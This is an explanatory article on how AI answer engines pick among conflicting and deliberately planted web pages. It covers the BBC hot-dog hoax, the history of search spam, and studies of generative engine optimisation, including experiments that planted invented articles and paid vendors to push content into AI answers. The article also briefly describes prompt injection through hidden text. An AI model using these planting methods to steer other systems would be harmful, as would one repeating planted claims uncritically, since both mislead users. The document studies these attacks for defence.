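# How answer engines should weigh conflicting and planted web sources

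## What is an answer engine, and why must it judge its sources?

An answer engine searches the web and uses a language model to write one answer, with citations, from the pages it finds. ChatGPT's search function, Perplexity and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results page all work this way. By March 2025 more than a billion people were using AI Overviews, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). An ordinary search engine ranks pages and leaves the reader to choose among them, but an answer engine also makes that choice. Web pages contradict one another, go out of date and sometimes exist only to sway whoever reads them, so the engine needs a way to decide which to rely on, even if nobody deliberately designed one.

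In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily a false page could get into answer engines' responses. He spent twenty minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist, and filled the lower places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes Germain as saying that in less than 24 hours the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude was not. The page almost certainly reached those answers through live search, not through training data as Schneier's title implies, because training a new model takes far longer than a day.

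Some of the answers mentioned that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire" to his page, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. Anyone can write that, and a hoaxer has more reason to do so than an honest reporter. An engine that trusted the page more because of it was relying on the author's own claim to be reliable.

Germain tested one page on one question, and the answer was easy to manipulate. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's search-trend data for the topic is a flat line. The question was a data void, meaning that few reliable pages address it, so whoever publishes first supplies the answer. Claude's result does not prove better judgement, since Gizmodo acknowledged that Claude may have been slower to pick up the page. When Gizmodo tried the question later, AI Overviews answered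 that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT, after some prodding, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source.

The change, whatever it was, had a limited effect. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview that followed the BBC story, the host searched for another of Germain's inventions, a page about traffic officers who excel at hula-hooping. AI Overviews repeated its claim about Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider made a rival hot-dog page that named her the champion, but the engine she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. He guesses that his own BBC article helped him because it repeated the claim on a second site, so the engine may have counted it as support even though he wrote it to expose the claim.

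### From question to answer

An answer engine first determines whether to search or answer at all. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search without being asked when a question would benefit from current information. Google tries to show AI Overviews only where it has high confidence in the quality of the response. Its 2025 document named data voids and satire as known hazards and reported improvements meant to keep both out of AI Overviews. Eleven months later, the hot-dog page, which was satire in a data void, still got into AI Overviews.

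Next the engine rewrites the question as search queries. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and follow up with a narrower query, such as the name of one drug candidate and the word "conference". Google runs several related queries at once, which it calls query fan-out. Its sample queries for a user with a lawn full of weeds include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". This step works as a judgement about sources, because the herbicide query favours pages by people who sell or review herbicides, and a page that matches none of the queries is never considered.

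Retrieval then collects candidate pages from an index, partly by judging their quality. Google's guide for website owners states that the company's AI features depend on its core ranking systems, which favour high-quality content, and on separate systems that block spam. Selection also depends on access. A site that blocks OpenAI's crawler, for instance, is not eligible for inclusion in ChatGPT's search results, however good its pages are.

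The sources an answer engine cites can differ greatly from the results of an ordinary web search. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 ranking questions, such as "rank the best smartphones", to four AI systems and to Google Search. For each question, they compared the sites each AI system cited with the sites in Google's top ten, dividing the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity. Even Gemini, which draws on Google's own search, averaged only 11.1%. This measure exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a system that cites three sites scores only 30% even if all three are among ten different sites in Google's top ten. The models tested are also no longer the newest. But for more than half of the questions, GPT-4o shared no sites with Google's first page, and that result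 doesn't depend on how overlap is calculated.

Chen and colleagues also classified the sources behind 300 consumer-electronics questions. Google drew 34% of its results from social and community platforms such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Bilibili, which host user-generated content (UGC). The share was 1% for Claude and 8% for GPT-4o, which relied more on independent media and review sites. When the user wanted to buy something, companies' own sites supplied 52 to 68% of the AI systems' citations. The AI systems also cited newer pages. In consumer electronics, the median age was between 62 and 90 days, compared with 130 for Google, although many pages had no usable date. Favoring newer pages helps the systems avoid outdated ones, but it also helps anyone who has just published a page to get it into their answers.

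After retrieving a large pool of passages, an answer engine reranks them to choose the few that the model will read. Together AI, which sells AI infrastructure, describes a fast first pass that gathers anything potentially relevant and a slower second pass that reorders the candidates by actual relevance. *Perplexity at a Glance*, from Vespa, whose search engine Perplexity uses, also describes picking out the most relevant passages before the model writes. Relevance is how well a passage matches a question, and Germain's page matched almost perfectly because he had written it to fit the question. Unless the builder adds a test of reliability at this stage, the engine ranks passages by relevance alone. Some builders do add one. OpenAI mentions "multiple factors" that should favour relevant and reliable information, without listing them, and Google sets a higher bar for questions about health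 and money.

An answer engine first retrieves texts, then has a language model answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In training AI Mode, its more conversational search product, Google rewarded statements that were likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supported. The second criterion does not ensure accuracy, because a model can faithfully repeat a false page. Google also concedes that if the vast majority of pages on a topic take one view, AI Mode's answer may reflect that imbalance.

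Small details of presentation, such as the order of the sources, also affect the answer at this step. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products and firms from a set of retrieved snippets, then shuffled the snippets and asked again. Well-known names moved by 2.3 places on average. Names from niche subjects, such as family law firms in Toronto, moved by 4.15, presumably because the model had learned little about them in training and had to rely on the snippets. Telling the model to use only the snippets reduced the niche figure to 0.46, which made the rankings more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

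Last, the engine attaches citations. A citation shows where a statement is supposed to have come from, but gives no reason for preferring that page to the others. OpenAI warns that citations can also be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

### What the reader no longer sees

People have always tried to fool search engines, but a ranked list at least shows the page, as Germain pointed out in the Scientific American interview. Someone who lands on his website and sees him call himself the world's greatest hot-dog-eating journalist can suspect that he may be biased. The list also puts competing pages side by side, so a reader can notice that six of ten results come from shops, or that the seventh result contradicts the first. An answer engine combines these pages into one written answer. That answer usually doesn't show which pages the engine read and set aside, or that sources disagreed, unless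 the model includes the disagreement.

Google has partly restored users' view of the sources. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes to how the company's AI features show links. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* describes links placed nearer the text they support and previews of the linked sites on desktop computers. Users can also select a filter that shows only web links. In its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google admits that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place.

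That advice leaves readers to judge the sources themselves, but few seem to do so, and when they don't, only the engine judges them. Germain put the fall in traffic from Google to other sites at as much as 70% for certain kinds of search since AI Overviews arrived, because people read the answer and stop.

### Disagreement, error and planting

Pages can mislead an answer engine, or conflict with each other, for different reasons. Two competent reviewers may test the same headphones and prefer different pairs. Neither has done anything wrong, and an answer that names one winner hides a disagreement the reader would want to know about. A page may also be mistaken or out of date. The advice to mix glue into pizza cheese, from the early days of AI Overviews, was an error of this kind. The engine took a bad source at face value, and there was no campaign behind it. The cure for error is usually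 a better or more recent source, and a mistake in one page will often stand out when compared with other pages written independently.

A planted page is a page or passage published mainly to change an answer engine's output, whether or not its content is true. Planting differs from an honest mistake because someone is working to defeat the checks that would expose an error. The person who plants one page can plant ten, date them all this week and make them agree in every detail, so the features that help expose an honest mistake instead make a false claim look credible. Gizmodo relays commercial examples from Germain's reporting. A maker of cannabis gummies got AI answers to falsely describe its products as free from side effects, and AI answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and gold retirement accounts came straight from press releases by the companies that ranked highly. Researchers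 have begun to measure how often such attempts succeed.

Planting content is one form of generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or repeat it. Some practitioners call it answer engine optimization. Much of it is legitimate. For example, a museum that corrects its opening hours and makes its site readable to crawlers is doing GEO, and the public benefits. Google's guide for website owners also gives GEO advice. It recommends correcting errors promptly and publishing first-hand reviews rather than rehashed summaries. It describes several popular tricks as unnecessary for Google Search, including creating special files for AI systems and
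splitting pages into small chunks.

Google's spam policy targets deception and manipulation, including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google added that wording on 15 May 2026; Gizmodo reported that the same sentence had not mentioned AI before. Germain's page, published three months earlier, would fit the new description well. Other cases are harder to judge because the policy often depends on purpose, which outsiders can't see from the pages alone. Writing a separate page for every variation of a question, for example, counts as abuse if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. The policy's rule against exploiting another site's reputation exempts press-release services, and a company blog that ranks the company's own product first may be vanity, ordinary advertising or planting.

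Planted evidence resembles what security researchers call prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, such as white text on a white background that tells any AI system to recommend a certain product. Prompt injection succeeds when the model follows the instruction, so the remedy is for the model to follow no instructions from the pages it retrieves, though this may be hard to achieve. Planted evidence contains no instructions and succeeds when the model accepts it as true. An engine can't solve this by rejecting everything it retrieves, because it would then have nothing to answer from. Prompt injection is a computer security problem, whereas weighing sources concerns text that a model reads as evidence, including hidden text if it makes a claim.

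### A water filter and nine articles

In an invented case that combines these difficulties, a user asks an answer engine whether a certain water filter is certified to remove lead. The filter is not in the certifying organisation's public register, but nine web articles say it is certified.

An engine that follows the steps above will tend to answer yes. Its rewritten queries will contain the filter's name and the words "certified" and "lead", which all nine articles match. The register matches poorly because it lists other filters, and the important fact is a missing entry, which has no text for a search to find. Unless the engine looks the filter up in the register, the model may write its answer without the strongest evidence against the claim, and the user will read one confident sentence followed by several links.

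An engine that has consulted the register still has to interpret what it finds, and a household with lead in its pipes may drink from the filter because of the engine's answer. The certifier might be slow to update its list, or might have entered the filter under another brand name, and in either case the nine articles would be right. The nine writers might have copied one press release, honestly or for pay, or each might have asked to see the certificate. The count is nine to one in every case, so counting pages can't distinguish these possibilities. The engine would need to know how each writer got the claim, and how likely the register would be to omit a filter that had passed.

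## How did search engines deal with spam, and which lessons carry over?

Search engines faced planted pages long before answer engines existed. They ranked pages by signals, which are measurable features that useful pages tend to have, such as the words of the query or links from other sites. Publishers who wanted visitors then gave their pages those features. This is called search engine optimisation (SEO), and much of it is harmless. Search companies call it spam when it deceives users or manipulates the ranking.

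A signal loses value once people target it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in the 1970s, and it is now called Goodhart's law. Suppose 60% of useful pages about a product have its name in the title, but only 10% of spam pages do. Rewarding that feature improves an engine's results, but it also gives spammers a reason to copy it. Once 60% of spam pages have it too, it no longer separates the two groups. If spammers overdo it and reach 90%, a name in the title becomes a mild sign of spam. How quickly a signal decays depends largely on how hard it is to copy, and adding a name to a title takes almost no effort.

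### Keywords

Early engines mostly matched words. In the paper that introduced Google, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) complained that a major engine had answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a three-word insult and a picture. The standard matching method favoured pages that resembled the query, so a very short page that repeated it ranked well. Publishers also abused any text that visitors couldn't see, which had made hidden page descriptions largely useless for ranking.

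Spammers soon filled whole pages with popular search terms, a practice known as keyword stuffing. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) described pornography sites that added thousands of unrelated keywords in invisible text. Because many engines gave extra weight to words in a site's address, spammers also created thousands of addresses such as buy-canon-rebel-300d-lens-case.camerasx.com. Germain's hot-dog page did well for a similar reason.

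### Links and link farms

Brin and Page wanted a signal that a page's author did not control. They borrowed the idea of academic citation, treating a link as a sign that someone else thought the page worth reading, and gave more weight to links from pages that were themselves well linked. The resulting score is PageRank. Gyöngyi and colleagues write it in a form that makes all the scores on a web of N pages add up to one:

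r(p) = α × [sum of r(q)/ω(q) over every page q that links to p] + (1 − α)/N

Here r(p) is the score of page p, and ω(q) is the number of links on page q, so a page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. The constant α is usually 0.85. Brin and Page explain the score as the chance of finding an imaginary surfer on the page. The surfer clicks links at random but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. The last term of the formula comes from those jumps and gives every page a minimum score, even if no other page links to it.

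A link farm exploits that minimum. For example, suppose a web has four pages: a newspaper, a forum, a shop and a helper page that the shop's owner also controls. The newspaper and the forum link to each other. The shop and the helper page each link to the newspaper, but no page links to either of them. The shop therefore gets only the minimum score, 0.15/4 = 0.0375, while the newspaper scores about 0.48 and the forum about 0.445.

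Now the owner removes both links to the newspaper and makes the shop and the helper page link to each other. The shop's score becomes 0.0375 + 0.85 × the helper's score, and the helper's becomes 0.0375 + 0.85 × the shop's. Both equations hold when each page scores 0.25. The newspaper and the forum also score 0.25, so the shop now ties with the newspaper, although only its owner has recommended it.

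A larger farm raises the shop's score further. If k helper pages link only to the shop, and the shop links back to all of them, the shop's score is (1 + 0.85k)/(1.85N). With a hundred helpers, that is about 46 times the score of an average page. The farm's total score is still only its share of the web's pages, but its links concentrate that score on the shop. Anyone who can create many pages cheaply can therefore give one of them a high score.

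Spammers also obtained links from sites they did not own. Google's spam policy lists many of their methods, including buying links, sending someone a product in exchange for a review with a link, and posting forum comments signed with the link "best pizza san diego". The wording matters because Google associates the words of a link with the page it points to. Brin and Page adopted this rule because other people often describe a page more accurately than its author does, but this reason no longer applies when the page's author also writes the links.

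### Trust from hand-checked pages

Brin and Page had also suggested that deliberately misleading the system could become "nearly impossible" if the surfer's random jumps led only to a chosen page or group of pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues built on this idea in TrustRank.

An expert first checks a small set of sites by hand and keeps the reputable ones as seeds. Only the seeds receive the minimum score that PageRank gives every page. As in PageRank, each page then passes on 85% of its trust, divided among the pages it links to, so trust fades with distance from the seeds and with the number of links on a page. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

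In the four-page example, with the newspaper as the only seed, the newspaper scores 0.54 and the forum 0.46. The shop and its helper score zero, however often they link to each other. If the owner posts a link to the shop on the forum, the forum passes half of its outgoing trust to the shop. The shop and its helper pass none back, so the shop's score rises to 0.31 while the newspaper's falls to 0.23. Such a small web exaggerates the damage, but Gyöngyi and colleagues recognised that spammers could get links from trusted pages. Spammers could post the links on unmoderated message boards, or publish "honey pots", which are useful pages that attract links and are then used to boost spam.

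The researchers tested TrustRank on about 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. To find seeds, they looked for sites from which many others could be reached by links, but the top of that list was full of spam. Some spammers had copied an entire web directory with its links, partly to score well on measures of this kind. After removing sites that no major directory listed, the researchers examined 1,250 by hand and kept 178. They required each seed to be run by an identifiable body, such as a government office, a university or a company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

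They then judged a separate sample of sites, of which 613 were usable and good and 135 were spam. Almost none of the sites with the highest TrustRank scores were spam. When they sorted sites into 20 groups by PageRank instead, nearly 20% of the sites in the second group were spam, as were 50% in two middle groups. TrustRank helped mainly among the top-ranked sites. When they counted the ten highest TrustRank groups as trustworthy, 86% of the sites in them were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and the cut-off excluded 45% of the good sites. The first author made the judgements himself, which could have biased them, though he had learned how by watching search companies' experts.

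TrustRank has two limits that matter for answer engines. First, more than a third of the sites had no incoming links, so the method could not tell the good ones from the bad. Many data voids probably have the same problem, because few people link to pages on subjects that few people write about. Second, "good" meant only that a site was not trying to deceive search engines, so a sincere page of mistaken medical advice could pass.

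### Content farms and human raters

Publishers next exploited the engines' preference for original text. Content farms paid writers small sums for huge numbers of articles on whatever people were searching for. The articles were original but added little to what was already online. Google's Panda update, in 2011, lowered the ranking of sites with a lot of such material. Its Penguin update, in 2012, mainly targeted bought and artificial links. Penguin at first demoted the sites those links pointed to, so people worried that a company could harm a rival by buying bad links to the rival's site. From 2016 Google mostly ignored the links instead.

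Google also employs people to judge samples of search results against a manual, its quality-rater guidelines. It uses their ratings to check whether a proposed change to its ranking systems improves the results, not to move individual pages up or down. The manual puts most weight on whether a page can be trusted, and tells raters to check what independent sources say about a site as well as what the site says about itself. A rater who follows that advice should give little weight to Germain's "this is not satire".

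Language models have since made content farms much cheaper to run. In March 2024, Google replaced its rule against automatically generated content with one against "scaled content abuse", meaning producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings (Google, 2024). The new rule applies whether a person or a machine wrote the pages because, Google explained, it was not always clear whether low-quality text came from a machine. The change was sensible because a test for machine authorship would also have caught useful pages and missed content farms that used human writers.

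### Borrowed reputations

When search engines began to favour reputable sites, spammers began to rent space on them. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. This is reasonable when one editorial team produces everything, but it also gives a casino advertiser a reason to pay a medical site to host its list of "best casinos". People in the search industry call this parasite SEO. It was one of the complaints in *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024), where the search consultant Lily Ray said that Google's results were the worst of her 14-year career.

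Google announced its rule against "site reputation abuse" two months later, together with one against buying expired domains for their past reputation. The first rule allows some outside material. Google would probably leave alone a news site's cooking section by a named freelancer, even if the section had paid links, as long as the site's editors clearly took responsibility for it. Google's current policy includes the example of a well-known business publication with an article that links to a marketplace for CBD oils. The article names no author or editor, cannot be reached from the publication's menus, and copies the marketplace's own text, so Google would probably act against it.

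Many news sites appeared in the results for a discount-code search in Germany before enforcement, but afterwards the top results contained no third-party content, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025). Google has since limited the penalties in Europe after discussions with the European Commission. From 30 August 2026, they no longer affect the results that users in the European Economic Area see, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google may instead rank the rented section separately from the rest of the site.

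Separate ranking may be the better model for answer engines too. A newspaper's reputation for reporting is good evidence about its news pages but weak evidence about a coupon section that another company runs. Ranking the section on its own record removes the undeserved credit it gets from the newspaper's reputation, without requiring proof that anyone meant to deceive.

### Google's 2026 policy on AI answers

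Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026) reports that Google added the manipulation of AI responses to its definition of spam on 15 May 2026. Google said it wanted to clarify that its spam policies covered all of Google Search. A site that breaks these policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. AI Overviews draw on the same index and ranking systems, so either penalty should also make the site's pages less likely to appear there.

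The policy clearly forbids older tricks, including hidden text, bought links that pass ranking credit, mass-produced pages and comment spam. It is much less clear about what counts as manipulating an AI answer. Google gives no separate list of examples, and the detailed rule on scaled content still refers only to search rankings. The guide for website owners extends that rule to AI responses, but it lists another common tactic, seeking "inauthentic" mentions across the web, among the things site owners can ignore because it "isn't as helpful as it might seem". This advice leaves unclear whether a company that pays for fifty forum posts praising its product is breaking a rule or just using an ineffective tactic.

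Companies that rank their own product first in a "best of" list are in a similar position. In early 2026, Ray found that several software companies with many such lists had lost 30 to 50% of their search visibility within weeks, mostly in the sections of their sites that held the lists, Search Engine Land reported. Google had not confirmed any change. Grow and Convert, a marketing agency that, like Ray, sells advice on the subject, replied that evidence from dozens of its clients suggested she was wrong.

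Ray later examined 100 searches for business software. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that 83% of the Google AI answers citing a company's self-ranked list did not recommend that company. Google's systems may discount self-praise, but testing this would require a comparison with similar companies that published no such lists, because any short recommendation leaves out most products. The figure does show that an answer can cite a company's page without recommending the company, so anyone measuring the success of a planted page should count citations and recommendations separately.

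A spam update followed from 24 to 26 June. There is little evidence that it enforced the new wording. Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026) noted that it came with no new policies, and Google described it as a normal update. Another update ran from 18 to 21 August and, according to Montti's *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (2026), targeted mass-generated AI pages. Rijo counts four spam updates in 2026 by early October.

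### What carries over

The history suggests that answer engines should prefer signals that are hard to fake. Repeating a keyword is free, and a hundred helper pages cost little more. A place on a reputable site costs a fee, but the fee alone is a poor test because honest and dishonest companies pay the same amount for a press release. The best signals are harder for a liar to get than for an honest publisher. One example is the water filter's entry in the certifier's register. A maker whose filter works can get the entry by passing the test, while a maker whose filter fails would have to corrupt or deceive the certifier.

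Engine builders should also expect publishers to adapt. The copied directories in the TrustRank study had corrupted the list of possible seeds before the researchers began to check it. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 follow-up, observed that no single method could detect every kind of spam. A defence that works against existing planted pages may therefore do worse against later ones, so its builders need to keep testing it on new pages.

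Search companies also learned to look for networks as well as single pages, because removing one page from a farm of a hundred changes very little. Gyöngyi and colleagues pointed to thousands of shop-like addresses that all led to the same machine, which nobody could have seen by reading one page. They also warned that a cluster of sites linking to one another may reflect a real relationship. This is a reason to discount suspicious networks before punishing them, as Google eventually did with bought links. If the nine articles about the water filter appear to come from one publisher, an answer engine can count them as one source. If that turns out to be a mistake, honest writers will have lost some influence but stayed in the results.

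### Where the comparison fails

A planted claim can reach an AI answer even if no other site links to its page. In a classic search engine, a new spam page without links had trouble outranking established ones on a popular subject. An answer engine can pick up a new page because a passage in it matches one of the engine's rewritten queries. Google's ranking systems protect its first page of results, but that protection may not extend to everything an AI answer uses, since few of the sites Gemini cited in Chen and colleagues' study were in Google's top ten.

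Search spam usually earned money only when people visited the page, whereas an answer engine can repeat a page's claim to someone who never visits it. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that commercial influence can enter an answer this way without disclosure. An advertiser's page may be labeled as sponsored, but someone who reads only the answer won't see the label if the model leaves it out.

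The difference that makes enforcement hardest is that people can plant text without having a website. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research at Cornell University in which as few as 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could often change what an AI system recommended. Google usually penalizes spam by demoting or removing a page or site, but here the page may be a long discussion that is otherwise honest and useful. Southern (2026) draws the same conclusion from the Cornell work in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Google can ask the host to remove the planted text, but the host may not know it is there. In October 2026, Google extended its advice on user-generated spam to tools that let people publish shared pages and AI-generated content, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google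 Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*.

In their work on TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues left 22 sites that hosted personal pages out of their sample, because so many different people wrote for each site that they could not call it good or bad. They noted that judging individual pages would avoid this problem. Even a page can be too large a unit for an answer engine to judge, because the model may use a single comment from it.

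Language models have one advantage over PageRank, which was computed from links alone. They can read a page's text and detect that a ranking's author has put himself first, or that a comment recommends a product nobody in the discussion had asked about. But spammers can easily change their wording.

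## How do planted pages get into AI answers?

The earliest research on GEO was about wording. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and presented it as help for website owners, who stood to lose visitors once engines answered questions directly. Later researchers found that how a text is written often matters less than where it appears.

### Rewriting a page

A ranked list shows how visible a page is by its place in the list. An answer mixes several pages, so Aggarwal and colleagues needed another measure. Their simplest one is the share of the answer's words that come with a citation to the page:

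visibility = words in the sentences that cite the page / words in the whole answer

A page's visibility is the share of the answer's words credited to it. When a sentence cites several pages, they split its words equally. Suppose a 200-word answer cites only a shop's page for a 20-word sentence, and cites both that page and a newspaper's page for a 30-word sentence. The shop's visibility is (20 + 15)/200, or 17.5%. A second version of the measure gives less weight to later sentences, because readers are more likely to read the opening. In a third version, a language model rates qualities such as the page's relevance and its influence on the answer.

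For each question, the researchers took Google's top five results, had a language model rewrite one of them, and had GPT-3.5 answer from all five. They tried nine kinds of rewrite. Some changed only the style, such as making the text simpler, more fluent or more authoritative. Others added statistics, quotations, references to sources or more of the question's keywords. Statistics, quotations and references worked especially well. The best gains were around 40%, which would raise the shop's visibility from 17.5% to 24.5%. On Perplexity, a commercial engine, the best gain was 37%. Results varied by subject. Because visibility is measured by word count, a page also gains visibility when an answer cites it only to contradict it.

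In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether such rewrites make an engine cite a page earlier, and whether they still help once competitors use them too. They used more than 1,900 shopping and information questions. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, only three of 54 combinations of rewrite and subject produced a statistically significant gain, the largest about a third of a place, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. Adding statistics, one of the best rewrites in the first study, moved pages back by 0.8 of a place on debate questions.

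Moving an unchanged page to the top of the texts given to GPT-4o-mini raised it by 0.7 to 2.8 places in the answer, depending on the subject. Puerto and colleagues concluded that traditional search optimisation, which improves a page's rank before the model reads it, still matters more than rewriting. They also let up to ten competing sellers use the two rewrites that had worked. The average gain shrank as more sellers used them and approached zero when all of them did. This was unavoidable because an answer can cite only one page first.

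The two studies conflict less than they seem, because a page can supply more of an answer's words without the model citing it any earlier. Better rewriting may also bring larger gains. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes an automated method that did up to 51% better than the strongest earlier rewrite, again measured by the page's share and position in the answer. Puerto and colleagues tested only honest improvements, so their result doesn't show that engines resist deceptive text.

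Laboratory studies like these usually start with the optimised page already among the texts the model reads. Commercial GEO firms can't count on that, as Wen and colleagues point out. The firms spread posts across outside sites that engines often cite, then repeatedly query live engines to see whether the client appears in the answers.

### From an ordinary post to a citation

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested the step missing from the laboratory studies. In March 2026 the team, at Fudan University in China, put 120 questions to six Chinese and four American answer engines and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. Each engine cited some sites more often than others. The 20 sites that DeepSeek cited most received 20.5% of its citations, compared with 70.8% for Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu.

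The researchers then tried to open accounts and publish harmless posts on 22 platforms behind frequently cited sites. Fifteen platforms had low or moderate barriers to both steps. Eighteen platforms reviewed posts within minutes or showed no delay. Reddit was among the harder platforms because some communities require a posting record and are strict about deleting posts.

In April the team invented the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a supposed way to protect spacecraft fuel tanks, and credited it to an institute that does not exist. They published one article about it on each of nine platforms. The articles contained distinctive names and figures, which the researchers called markers, so that they could recognise the material in answers that did not cite it. Within seven days, eight of the ten engines had cited an article, all except DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

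Engines often cited the articles without repeating their claims. Once an engine had cited the invented protocol, it cited the articles in 63% of its later answers on average, but only 32% of those answers contained a marker. Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its later answers and never repeated a marker. Both averages leave out the days before an engine found the articles. Over the whole week, and with two other test subjects included, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker.

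In a longer test, the team left the articles up for eleven days and then deleted them. Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, still cited the deleted articles on the protocol during the last four days of the test. A planted page's claims may therefore keep appearing in answers for a while after a platform removes the page.

A repeat of the experiment used ten more inventions, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television programme, with three posts for each. The number of engines that cited an invention's posts ranged from none to eight, and was typically five. Across 2,100 answers, 32% cited a post and 29% contained a marker. DeepSeek again cited no posts. No engine cited the posts about a scented storage box, apparently because the engines misread its name and searched for something else.

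These experiments give unusually strong evidence that planted posts changed the engines' answers, since the markers could have come only from those posts. But ruling out other sources required data voids, topics with little or no other coverage, like the one behind Germain's hot-dog ranking. Even then, an engine asked about the protocol could have said that it found no independent source.

The researchers also invented an imaging technique and paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote it. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had put 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had earlier posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. One purchase checked on one engine shows that such a service can work and how little it may cost, but doesn't establish a success rate.

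China Central Television had already shown something similar in its consumer-rights broadcast on 15 March 2026, which followed an industry insider who made up a fitness wristband with impossible technical features. According to Caixin Global, the insider used special software to produce more than ten fake articles about the wristband, and within days two AI models ranked it highly. The demonstration was chosen for television, and viewers could not know how many attempts had failed. It goes further than the Cactus Gravity Protocol in one respect, because the invented wristband ranked well even though real wristbands exist.

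In the Fudan tests, an invented keyboard did worse than the wristband. Only three of the ten engines cited it, and fewer than 5% of their answers after the first citation contained a marker. An engine may find a page about a made-up product and still use little of its content.

### A network of paid accounts

Experiments with invented content can't show how much planting goes on. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure one commercial operation in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. Those accounts also promoted other clients, so the researchers searched for those clients' names, found more accounts that promoted them, and repeated the process.

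The researchers counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared identical or similar titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. Writing about the same product as another account was not enough, because many honest people do that too. The researchers analysed 1,985 accounts on the platforms Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. Those accounts had published 466,357 articles that the researchers classed as paid placements.

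Apart from the two articles the researchers had ordered, all of this is inference. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. The researchers recognised the others from typical title wording, the account's history or a trained classifier. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with the label on 89% of them. The checker judged that 92% of the accounts the rule accepted belonged to the network, but this figure is less reassuring than it looks because the sample held only seven ordinary accounts and the rule wrongly accepted five of them. On the other hand, the search also missed part of the network, because it reached only accounts whose titles contained a name the researchers had looked for.

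Of the network's placements for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted legal consumer goods and services such as cat food, bicycles and exam preparation. Health products made up 17% and financial services 14%, and bad recommendations in either category can do harm. Many accounts had names that suggested a news outlet or an expert, but the median account on Bilibili had nine followers. With so few readers, the articles depended on search engines and answer engines to find them.

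To see whether that happened, Tang and colleagues put buyers' questions to nine answer engines in October 2026. They traced the cited pages to the network at three levels of strictness:

- At the strict level, a network account wrote the page. This covered 4.5% of the pages that the researchers could retrieve.
- The extended level adds pages elsewhere whose title closely matches a network article about the same client, or whose byline names a network account. It covered 7.2%.
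- The broad level adds every page that names the client. It covered 20%.

The strict level misses copies on other sites and accounts that the researchers never found. The broad level includes independent reviews and news reports. The network's real share probably lies between the two. The 20% figure is a poor estimate of planted content because a famous product with no paid articles could score highly on it.

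The researchers used a second set of 14 questions to test whether answers named the network's clients. For comparison, they counted how often the same answers named a leading non-client brand in the category. The table gives the share of cited pages at each level and the results of the naming test for five of the engines.

| Engine | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
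|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| All engines tested | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% | 52% | 68% |

The researchers tested older ChatGPT and Gemini models through APIs, so the results in those two rows may not match what users of the current products see.

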